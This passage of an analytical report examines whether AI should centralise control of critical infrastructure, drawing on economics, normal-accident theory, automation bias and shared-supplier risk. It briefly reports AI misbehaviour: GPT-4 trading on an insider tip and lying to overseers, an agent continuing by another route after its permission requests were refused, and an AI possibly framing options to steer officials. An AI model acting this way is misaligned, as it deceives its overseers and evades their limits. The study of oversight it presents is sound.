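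The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that takes every order in which they could arrive and gives each party the average of what its arrival adds. With three parties there are six orders. A manager arrives before headquarters in three of them, joins headquarters before the other manager does in one, and completes the group in two. Write *v* for the extra yield when one manager and headquarters work with one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone has nothing to work with, but a manager and headquarters together have both cafés, which gives an incentive of λ*v*/6. If the managers own the cafés, the incentive is *v*/6 from working with headquarters plus α*v*/2 from working alone. The value of the complete group is the same either way, so it drops out. Central ownership gives the managers a stronger incentive when

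λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the assets as when it doesn't, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. Central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' investment is valuable enough. If the manager has no autonomy (α = 0), any coordination gain makes centralisation worthwhile. At α = 0.3, λ has to exceed 1.9.

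Local knowledge reverses the result, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show in a theorem that formalises Hayek's argument. They suppose that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that the manager cannot hand that knowledge over. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing extra to bring to a deal with the first manager, because it lacks the second manager's knowledge. Central ownership loses its coordination advantage, but managers still invest more when they own their cafés, so local ownership is always better.

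AI changes the theorem's main assumption by making local knowledge easier to transfer. It can read old records, learn working habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that people missed. The paper contrasts Hayek's shopkeeper, who knew which stock was spare, with Walmart's analysts in Arkansas, who can now see each store's sales in detail. Once this knowledge can be transferred along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

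The other effect concerns how much the centre can handle. With *N* local units, of which headquarters can process only *K* in time to coordinate them, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

This assumes that the units are alike and that coordination multiplies the yield by the same λ whichever units it joins. For three units with α = 0.3, the required gain falls from 4.8 when headquarters can process one unit to 1.6 when it can process all three. The 4.8 figure may be too high, because the equations remove all the joint value of a unit that headquarters owns but cannot process. If such a unit kept its ordinary value and lost only the coordination gain, the required gain would be 1 + (*N*/*K*)α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1), which is lower whenever headquarters cannot process every unit.

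| Units the centre can process, out of three | Gain needed in the published condition | Gain needed if other units keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

More processing power favours a central decision-maker under both versions, but by much less under the second. The two versions give the same result once the centre can handle everything, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to approach that point.

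They point out that estimates of conscious human reasoning go as low as 60 bits a second, while the language models they cite could take in hundreds of pages, or even a couple of thousand, in one pass. But to count towards *K*, the centre must also receive current data about a unit, understand them and decide before the moment to act has passed. A large reading capacity does not help with the glassworks if the data leave out the state of the furnace.

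### Evidence from retailing, and its limits

The clearest evidence for the model comes from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it had software that generated replenishment orders for each store. Central managers, rather than store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much.

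Both companies moved decisions to the centre once they could send the information there, as the model predicts. But a cookie shop makes similar decisions every day, soon finds out whether they were right, and suffers little harm from a bad batch. A coordinator dealing with a fuel shortage during a bank run has far fewer chances to learn, and its mistakes do much more damage.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on market concentration. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger. These figures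 are weaker evidence, because a large chain can still let its store managers decide what to stock. Most of the change came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict AI's effects. In the one AI trial they mention, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several forces that work against centralisation. Machine learning handles common situations well but can fail in rare ones, where it has little data to learn from. In many settings, people are still better at reading faces and handling objects. Even if AI made every decision, a local controller would sometimes act faster and more reliably than a distant one, because signals take time to travel and connections fail. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect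 these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

However, a system meant to stabilise several sectors would exist mainly to handle these cases. Severe emergencies are rare, and no two are quite alike. According to the paper, local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. Its general argument for centralisation is therefore more convincing for routine coordination, such as scheduling deliveries around the cheapest hours for electricity, than for the crises a coordinator would have to handle.

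### Could AI strengthen the local operators instead?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but argues that it could equally decentralise them. Goldfarb points out that headquarters can hold important knowledge as well as local managers. In a franchise, headquarters often has the hard-won knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow a manual. If AI makes knowledge easier to transfer, it can also spread that expertise outwards, so that a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

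Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this. They say that moving knowledge from headquarters to the local units can make decentralisation possible where it wasn't before, though they still favour centralisation when coordination matters a lot. In their terms, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α because she can do more alone. If α rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in the two-unit model, the coordination gain needed for centralisation rises from 1.9 to 3.1. AI could plausibly raise α and λ together, and the model doesn't predict which would rise faster.

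Goldfarb's case depends on small actors getting the technology, and he thinks they will. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. He adds that open models and competition between developers would limit any one developer's power. He doesn't claim the result would be safe, since cheap access to powerful tools also helps people who plan cyberattacks or spread false information.

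One of his examples suggests how local decisions and central power can exist together. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify give millions of small sellers tools for logistics and payments. The sellers still choose what to sell and at what price, but they all rely on the platform. Critical infrastructure could develop in the same way, with many operators making their own decisions using one company's AI.

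Making operators more capable would not settle who has to give way. In the 300 MW example, better forecasting would help each group know its own losses, and perhaps reduce them, but it would not lead other industry to accept 171 MW. Goldfarb's argument therefore weakens the case for moving all the knowledge to the centre, but the sectors would still need a way to resolve conflicts between them.

### From one firm to separately governed sectors

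The café model is easy to apply too broadly. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with using it to draw conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. A coordinator of finance, energy and supply chains would also be very different from a chain of cafés. The model compares incentives to invest under different ownership. It assumes that when everyone works together, output is the same whoever owns the assets, so it cannot show whether a central controller would handle a blackout better than several separate ones.

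The model also assumes that the parties agree on the ownership arrangement and share the proceeds. Banks, grid operators and ports have separate owners and regulators, and some of what they protect, such as lives, cannot be divided into shares. The model sets λ at 1 or above, so central coordination can never reduce the value of an investment, although a real coordinator can make things worse, as the planner did with the glassworks. The model also leaves out the possibility that a headquarters uses its position against the people who depend on it.

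*Interdependent Scheduling Games* (2016) uses disaster relief as an example of how separate operators depend on each other, since crews have to repair roads before anyone can deliver supplies over them. If a road agency repairs the busiest roads first and the relief organisation's warehouse is on a quiet one, the supplies arrive late even if both work efficiently.

*Interdependent Network Recovery Games* (Smith, González and colleagues, 2017) measured the cost of such separate decisions on the power and water networks of Shelby County, Tennessee. The study simulated 1,000 earthquakes at each of several magnitudes between 6 and 9. In one version, a single planner chose the repairs for both networks to minimise the cost of repairing them, running them and leaving customers without service. In another, the power and water operators each repaired their own network step by step, with little information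 about what the other would do next.

Separate decisions cost more than central planning, and the gap widened as the earthquakes grew stronger. At every magnitude reported, the power operator alone was at some point in the recovery paying more than the central planner paid for both networks. Smith and colleagues think this probably happened because the water operator kept repair resources that the power network needed more. The central planner had the same total resources but could move them between the networks. Part of its advantage therefore came from pooling repair crews, which two operators could also agree to do without a central decision-maker.

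Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues (2015) found in tests for *Interdependent network restoration* that operators could also greatly reduce the loss from separate decisions by telling each other what they planned to repair. Smith and colleagues also got lower costs this way, especially after severe damage, but they proved that the exchange of plans may never end. In one of their examples, each operator wants to start with a component that cannot work until the other has made a repair. Each sees that the other has left that repair until last, so both change their plans. The new plans bring the needed repairs forward, so both change back, and the cycle repeats.

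Such cycles were very rare in moderate earthquakes (one case in 1,000 at magnitude 7 after six rounds of sharing) but far more common in stronger ones. A person or program with authority to break the tie could end them. That authority is much narrower than the power to choose every repair, and it may provide much of the benefit.

These studies probably overstate how well a central planner would perform. They give their planner the complete data that Hayek said no single mind could have: what has broken, what each repair costs and which components depend on which. *Decentralized Decision Making for the Restoration of Interdependent Networks* (2020) points out that operators communicate poorly after a disaster and often lack the information they need to decide. Poor communication would leave a central planner short of information too. A fairer test would give the planner late and partly wrong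 reports and measure how much of its advantage remained.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow found a similar conflict when studying accidents rather than markets. His theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone understands what is happening when it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

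In *Accidents, Normal*, a summary of normal accident theory, Perrow argues that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of authority. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local ones, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures that have combined unexpectedly. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once.

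Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures coincided, though the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw the problem afresh prevented the rest from melting.

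Perrow lists banking and financial systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. Supply chains are often looser, because a warehouse full of spare parts gives people time to find another supplier. A coordinator that can track every warehouse and redirect any truck could remove some of that slack, because large reserves in each place would start to look wasteful and their owners might reduce them to save money. The sectors would then work more efficiently on ordinary days but depend more on the coordinator making the right decisions during disruptions.

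AI would help with the dilemma where the difficulty is the amount of information, because a single system could follow the whole network and also examine each piece of equipment in it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's two effects would amount to roughly this in a control room. AI would help less with an accident like Three Mile Island, where the readings pointed to the wrong explanation and the designers had not conceived of what was happening in the core. A coordinator trained on past events could make the same mistake in several sectors at once. It would also add connections between those sectors, creating new ways for small failures to combine.

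Perrow found that organisations running dangerous systems usually erred on the side of centralisation, which he attributes to designers' and managers' preference for centralising power. If he is right, an organisation's choice of a central coordinator is poor evidence that the work requires one. He acknowledges, however, that an immediate central response to a failure has advantages. One example is the Texas operators' order for further power cuts while the nine-minute timers ran.

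Some safety engineers consider Perrow too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which can add complexity. Designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Controllers can therefore make local decisions safely.

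Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of relying on local initiative in systems that remain tightly coupled. They cite an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions without knowing how they would combine. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. That authority works because it is simple and the sailor can only call off a landing, not order one. A power grid has no equally safe option, because refusing to disconnect customers can bring down the whole grid, and disconnecting the wrong ones can shut off its fuel.

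In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommends splitting such systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepts that this is less efficient. The 300 MW example roughly illustrates the trade-off. A fixed rule of equal cuts needs no coordinator and costs about €18,600 more than the best plan when the planner's figures are right. When the planner misses the furnace, the rule costs about €39,600 less than the planner's plan. On average, the coordinator saves money only if it makes that kind of mistake in fewer than about one emergency in three. A good coordinator might well make it less often, but the calculation leaves out what its owner could do with the authority between emergencies.

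## How human approval can become a formality

A coordinator can gain decision authority without anyone formally granting it. Suppose a grid company installs an AI that recommends which customers to cut off in a shortage, and an operator must approve each recommendation. The operators approve nearly everything, so the company stops asking them about small cuts. Later it employs fewer operators because they have less to do. The remaining operators still have the final say under the rules, but they have less time and less practice.

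Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, expect human approval to become a formality through a series of small, reasonable savings. An organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. The loss of control is gradual and easier to miss than the savings. The organisation also adapts its staffing, screens and other software to the system, so going back becomes expensive.

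*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure and warns that operators can keep nominal authority while losing effective control. Only 40 of the sources dealt with control, which shows how much people have written about it, not how often it fails. Most of the experiments come from medicine and software, so applying their results to control rooms takes some guesswork.

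### More decisions than people can check

If a system makes 5,000 decisions a day, one reviewer on an eight-hour shift has less than six seconds for each. People who use AI agents on their computers already face a similar problem, because the agents keep asking for permission to act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about such agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a short command might look routine but run unknown code hidden in a script.

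High approval rates are hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than from growing trust. A manager who sees operators accept 99 per cent of recommendations can't tell from that figure alone whether the recommendations are excellent or the operators have stopped reading them.

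The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In a control room, approving a plan for power cuts may take one click, but rejecting it means producing another plan while the shortage gets worse.

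Thapa and colleagues suggest timing the whole response, from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. That includes checking the alert, understanding it, getting approval, acting and confirming that the action worked. In an emergency like the one in Texas, operators would have to do all of this in the nine minutes before relays disconnected the power stations.

### Following wrong advice

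Even a reviewer with enough time may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes and no patient depended on the answers.

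Other experiments found lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice, and in another 29 they corrected a mistake after seeing good advice. The 7 per cent isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but appeared to make the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9 per cent or less in both groups.

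Some of the research probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

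Grid operators and bank supervisors have more in common with these judges than with online workers. But judges hear cases all the time and can learn where a tool goes wrong, while an operator may see one severe emergency in a career. Training may not make up for this lack of experience. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, who reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

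### Losing the skill to act alone

An operator can overrule a system safely only if she can do the job without it. The best-known evidence that AI erodes such skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors there found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that related measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly.

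A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The AI hadn't improved their results, so perhaps they never depended on it. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI. Once they stopped using it, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The margins of error don't rule out a modest decline in either group.

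*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a quicker effect in a reading comprehension experiment with 168 participants. People who had worked with an AI and then lost access to it solved 76 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 89 per cent for people who never had one. They also skipped more problems. This looks like reduced effort within a single session rather than a skill fading over years.

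The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling is mixed. The risk may be greater in infrastructure, because a doctor who stops using AI can practise on patients the same week, while grid operators rarely face a real emergency. Fallback operation depends on operators' skills as much as on spare generators, so a company that relies on fallback operation would need regular drills with the AI coordinator switched off.

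### When the system sets the options

A reviewer's judgement also depends on what the system presents. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They could see the whole image and were free to disagree, but the missing prompt seems to have affected where they looked. The study was small, and the test set contained unusually many AI errors.

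Omissions would be harder to notice in a crisis that crosses sectors, because no single image contains everything the system left out. The economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada worry about this in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). They argue that officials may have no real choice if an AI offers one sensible option and one potentially disastrous one. They add that an AI built to optimise might present the options this way to keep officials from choosing one it rates as inferior.

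A coordinator might offer a choice between cutting power to factories and risking a blackout, without mentioning that a neighbouring grid has power to spare. An official who chose to cut off the factories would have made a real decision, but the system would have largely determined it by leaving out the third option. Golden and colleagues' energy-crisis program has a milder form of the same weakness, because analysts review scenarios that a language model wrote.

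The system's own account of its reasons is a poor check. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. Refusing permission may not be an effective check either. After one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

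### The personal risk of saying no

If an operator rejects the AI's plan and a hospital then loses power, investigators can compare her decision with the recommendation, and she will have to explain why she trusted her own judgement over the AI's. If she accepts the plan and it fails, she can say that she followed the approved procedure.

Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow wrong AI advice, and for disregarding available information if they reject correct advice. He also cites a report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

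Fear of blame can also slow the adoption of AI. Danielsson and Uthemann note that senior bank managers, who can be held to account, may see AI as an unacceptable personal risk compared with the technology they know. Once most banks used AI, the same fear would probably encourage adoption, because managers would then have to justify not using it.

Performance targets can discourage disagreement even if nobody criticises it. An operator whose employer counts how many cases she clears in an hour loses time whenever she stops to question one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that operators working under such targets face no career penalty for overriding a system. The advice is sensible, but the evidence on personal risk is mainly legal and organisational reasoning, and is much weaker than the evidence on automation bias.

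### A formula for control

Shu and Wei propose a way to measure when authority has moved. They give each decision-maker, whether a person, a committee or an AI, a score for its control:

control = decision rate × impact × reach × share that takes effect.

The rate is the number of decisions in a given period, and the impact is the average size of their consequences. Reach is the number of processes or places that each decision affects. The last term is the share of decisions that the system can put into effect without outsiders having any real chance to reverse them. It is 0 for a system that only advises and 1 for a system that nobody can effectively overrule.

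In an example with invented figures, a committee makes two decisions a day, each with an impact of 100 and a reach of 3, and all of them take effect. Its score is 2 × 100 × 3 × 1 = 600. An AI makes 5,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1 and the same reach, so its score is 15,000 times the share that takes effect. Its score exceeds the committee's once that share passes 4 per cent (600/15,000). At that point, people could still be seriously reviewing almost 96 per cent of the AI's decisions. If they only sign the forms, the share is higher than it appears on paper.

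The result depends heavily on the impact scores. If each committee decision had an impact of 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would need a share of 40 per cent. Nobody knows the right scores for a real organisation, and Shu and Wei accept that the model still needs calibrating. Multiplying the terms also treats a hundred minor decisions as equal to one major one, but rescheduling a hundred deliveries is not equivalent to closing a port.

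The model is more convincing about how small risks add up. Suppose each of the AI's 5,000 daily decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(5,000 × 365) ≈ 84 per cent.

A reviewer would see an almost perfect record on any given day.

Shu and Wei propose three limits on AI. It should have no authority over irreversible decisions, such as shutting down critical infrastructure or selling off very large financial holdings. It should have no direct control over critical resources, such as energy controls, capital accounts or large computing clusters. It should not increase its own permissions or capacity faster than a low rate set by outsiders, unless those outsiders approve. According to their theorem, these limits keep every AI's control score below that of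 the most powerful human institution.

According to the proof, the limits cap an AI's score, but the proof doesn't show that this cap is lower than the human score. Suppose the AI's 5,000 daily decisions are all minor changes to delivery times, which take effect without review. None is irreversible, affects a critical resource or expands the AI's permissions, so all three limits hold. The AI still scores 15,000, compared with the committee's 600.

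Even the cap is doubtful, because the third limit restricts only how fast an AI can expand its own authority, and slow growth can continue indefinitely. The AI's owner could also buy it more computing power, which raises the decision rate in Shu and Wei's equations. The proof ends by comparing humans and AI only on irreversible decisions, critical resources and expansion. Humans have more authority in these areas because the assumptions have already removed it from the AI, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion.

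The limits could still be good policy, but read strictly, they would forbid much automatic stabilisation. An AI that took over automatic generation control or automatic load shedding would have direct control of energy. It might also make irreversible decisions, since a patient could die during an outage even if the utility restored power within an hour. A workable limit would have to specify how much power the AI could cut, for how long and under what conditions.

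### Six questions about a systemic crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann ask six questions to assess whether a task suits AI. They use their own judgement, rather than measurements, to answer these questions for tasks ranging from routine compliance to handling a global systemic crisis, in which failures spread through the financial system and damage the wider economy.

| Question | Fraud and compliance | Global systemic crisis |
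|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Ample | Very rare or unavailable |
| Do the rules stay fixed? | Almost entirely | No, they can all change |
| Are the objectives clear? | Yes | Complex and conflicting |
| Does one authority decide? | Yes | No, several do, across countries |
| Is it clear who is responsible for mistakes? | Mostly | Unclear even afterwards |
| How serious are mistakes? | Small | Very severe |

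A typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis only one year in 43, so an AI has few examples to learn from, and they differ in the details that matter most. Many crises involve heavy borrowing and panic, but the 2008 crisis spread mainly through risky American mortgages repackaged into complex investments. The authorities understood the importance of these investments only afterwards.

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that governments also rewrite rules during a crisis, as Switzerland did when it rescued Credit Suisse. Ministers usually take charge because only political leaders have the legitimacy to bypass laws or decide who bears large losses. An AI might help them by simulating the options, but nobody could give it a complete objective beforehand, because choosing the objective is part of the ministers' decision.

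The same six questions are useful outside finance. Routine grid frequency control does well on most of them, because the operator has continuous readings, a fixed target and clear responsibility. A fuel shortage that coincided with a bank run would do badly on all of them. It would have even fewer precedents than a purely financial crisis, and more authorities would have to agree on whether to protect payments, heating or food deliveries first.

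Danielsson and Uthemann expect officials to trust an AI because it does routine work well, and then to give it harder jobs for which it has much less data. An excellent record at detecting fraud is weak evidence that a system can handle a bank run. Eventually, officials may be unable to switch the AI off without leaving a vital function uncovered.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Waiting for human approval can sometimes be more dangerous than acting without it. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could compress financial crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours, because banks' systems would all react quickly to the same signals. A committee would probably meet too late. They suggest automated facilities that could release liquidity while the banks' systems are still calculating whether to withdraw money.

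People can also make a good system's results worse. In a trial reviewed by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The investigators did not test why the physicians gained so little, but they suggest that some dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression.

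Whether to delegate depends on the cost of delay and the cost of errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each minute of delay costs €20 million, and that people need ten minutes to decide while the AI acts at once. People make a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time and the AI 5 per cent. If a serious mistake costs €2 billion, the expected cost is €220 million with people and €100 million with the AI. If it costs €10 billion, the expected cost is €300 million with people and €500 million with the AI. The AI is the better choice if a mistake costs less than €5 billion.

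This calculation needs a reliable error rate, which is hard to get for rare events. If each mistake costs €2 billion, the AI loses its advantage when it errs more than 11 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a 5 per cent error rate from an 11 per cent one would take roughly a hundred comparable emergencies. With one crisis year in every 43, a single country would need over 4,000 years to experience that many. Simulations can supply more cases, but only of the kinds their designers thought to include.

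Delegation is therefore easiest to defend for narrow actions that can do only limited harm. The first automatic power cut in Texas is one example, because people set its size and trigger in advance. A central bank could similarly let a program lend up to a set amount against good collateral.

Even that facility could cause trouble, because traders adapt to whatever the authorities do. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that private AI systems might create runs or forced sales to trigger a bailout that benefits their owners. A low limit on automatic lending would make this less profitable, but officials would have to decide on any larger loan, perhaps within minutes.

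## When separate operators depend on the same AI or cloud supplier

Several sectors can rely on one company even if no one builds a system to coordinate them. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen payments, a grid operator uses the same model to forecast demand, and a logistics firm uses it to plan deliveries. Each has its own staff and rules, and none can give orders to the others. But the company behind the model is now a critical supplier, meaning an outside firm whose model, cloud or software many essential operators depend on.

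If the service breaks down, all three operators lose it at once. If the model has a flaw, they can all keep running while making the same mistake. The supplier can also change or withdraw the service, which may give it some authority over sectors it does not formally run.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that thousands of companies already use AI models from a very small number of providers, because the underlying systems cost so much to develop. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They also warn that a failure in an AI system governing the power grid or a telecoms network could quickly cause a financial crisis by paralysing digital payments and trading platforms.

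### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a bank, a grid operator and a logistics firm each run their own controller, and each controller has an independent 1 per cent chance of a disabling fault in any year. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three instead depend on a shared service with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is one in 200, which is 5,000 times as high.

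| Yearly figures | Three separate controllers | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given operator fails | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least one operator fails | 2.97% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all three fail | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| Average number of operators failing | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Switching to the shared service halves each operator's own risk, so each has a good reason to do it. The danger is visible only when all three are considered together. If one failure costs €100 million and costs simply add up, separate controllers cost €3 million a year on average. The shared service costs less than that unless a joint failure does more than €600 million of damage, twice as much as three separate failures. Damage on that scale might well occur in interdependent sectors, since a grid operator restoring power needs fuel deliveries, and the delivery firm needs a working bank to pay for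 the fuel.

The figure of 5,000 holds only if the separate controllers are fully independent, which they never quite are. If a storm disables all three in one year out of 1,000, whatever software they use, sharing a supplier makes a joint failure only about six times more likely. The comparison also understates one part of the danger, because a shared fault affects all the operators at once. Three unrelated faults in the same year would probably occur months apart, leaving two operators to help the third.

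### Two outages

Cecchetti and colleagues use the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 (which they misdate to 2025) as an example of how one failure can spread when a critical service has few suppliers. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed because the software expected 20 pieces of input and the update supplied 21. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took six days to get about 97 per cent back online.

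The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, began in a system designed to keep working if one part failed. Many AWS services in the northern Virginia region rely on a database called DynamoDB, and three independent copies of a program kept its network address up to date. According to Amazon, one copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during a routine clean-up, leaving the database with no address. The automatic repair failed, and engineers had to intervene. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours and affected customers as far away as Britain, including Lloyds Bank.

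The two outages are good evidence that a small technical fault at one supplier can stop work at many unrelated organisations, and that recovery can take far longer than finding the fault. Neither outage started in an AI model or brought down a power grid. They are much weaker evidence of the damage that would follow if the same supplier also ran the controls of a grid or a payment system.

### Making the same mistake

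A shared mistake can be harder to notice than an outage because every system appears to be working. Suppose all three operators use the same model, and it underestimates how cold the weekend will be. The grid operator schedules too few power stations, the logistics firm holds too little heating fuel, and the bank expects fewer emergency withdrawals than it gets. Any one of these errors might be manageable if the other two operators had prepared properly.

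Cecchetti and colleagues point out that traditional financial stress tests would largely miss this danger. Those tests track what banks owe each other, so they can follow a default from one bank to the next. But two banks that owe each other nothing can still fail together if they use the same flawed model or receive the same corrupted data.

Cecchetti and colleagues accept that herding among financial firms is older than modern AI. Risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and the four largest providers of financial risk management systems already have more than half the market. AI could make herding worse by leading more firms to react to news in the same way. Some economists expect the opposite, arguing that AI processes information better than people do and should make markets more efficient. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this argument holds only in perfect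 markets.

Discovering a flaw in a shared model could itself cause damage. People who rely on an algorithm often abandon it quickly once they see it make a mistake. If hundreds of investment firms learned on the same morning that their shared model misjudged a type of bond, many would try to sell at once. A grid operator that learned of a flaw in its model would have to choose between using a model it no longer trusted and returning to methods its staff had not practised.

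Cecchetti and colleagues compare eleven existing features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as common exposures and the lack of substitutes. Two of these features, concentration among providers and uniformity of models, each contribute to four of the five sources. The comparison rests on the committee's judgement and does not estimate the size of any of the risks.

### Why more users do not dilute a shared risk

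Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to express the argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper about AI agents that can take actions such as moving money. Both work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the paper gives only their own views.

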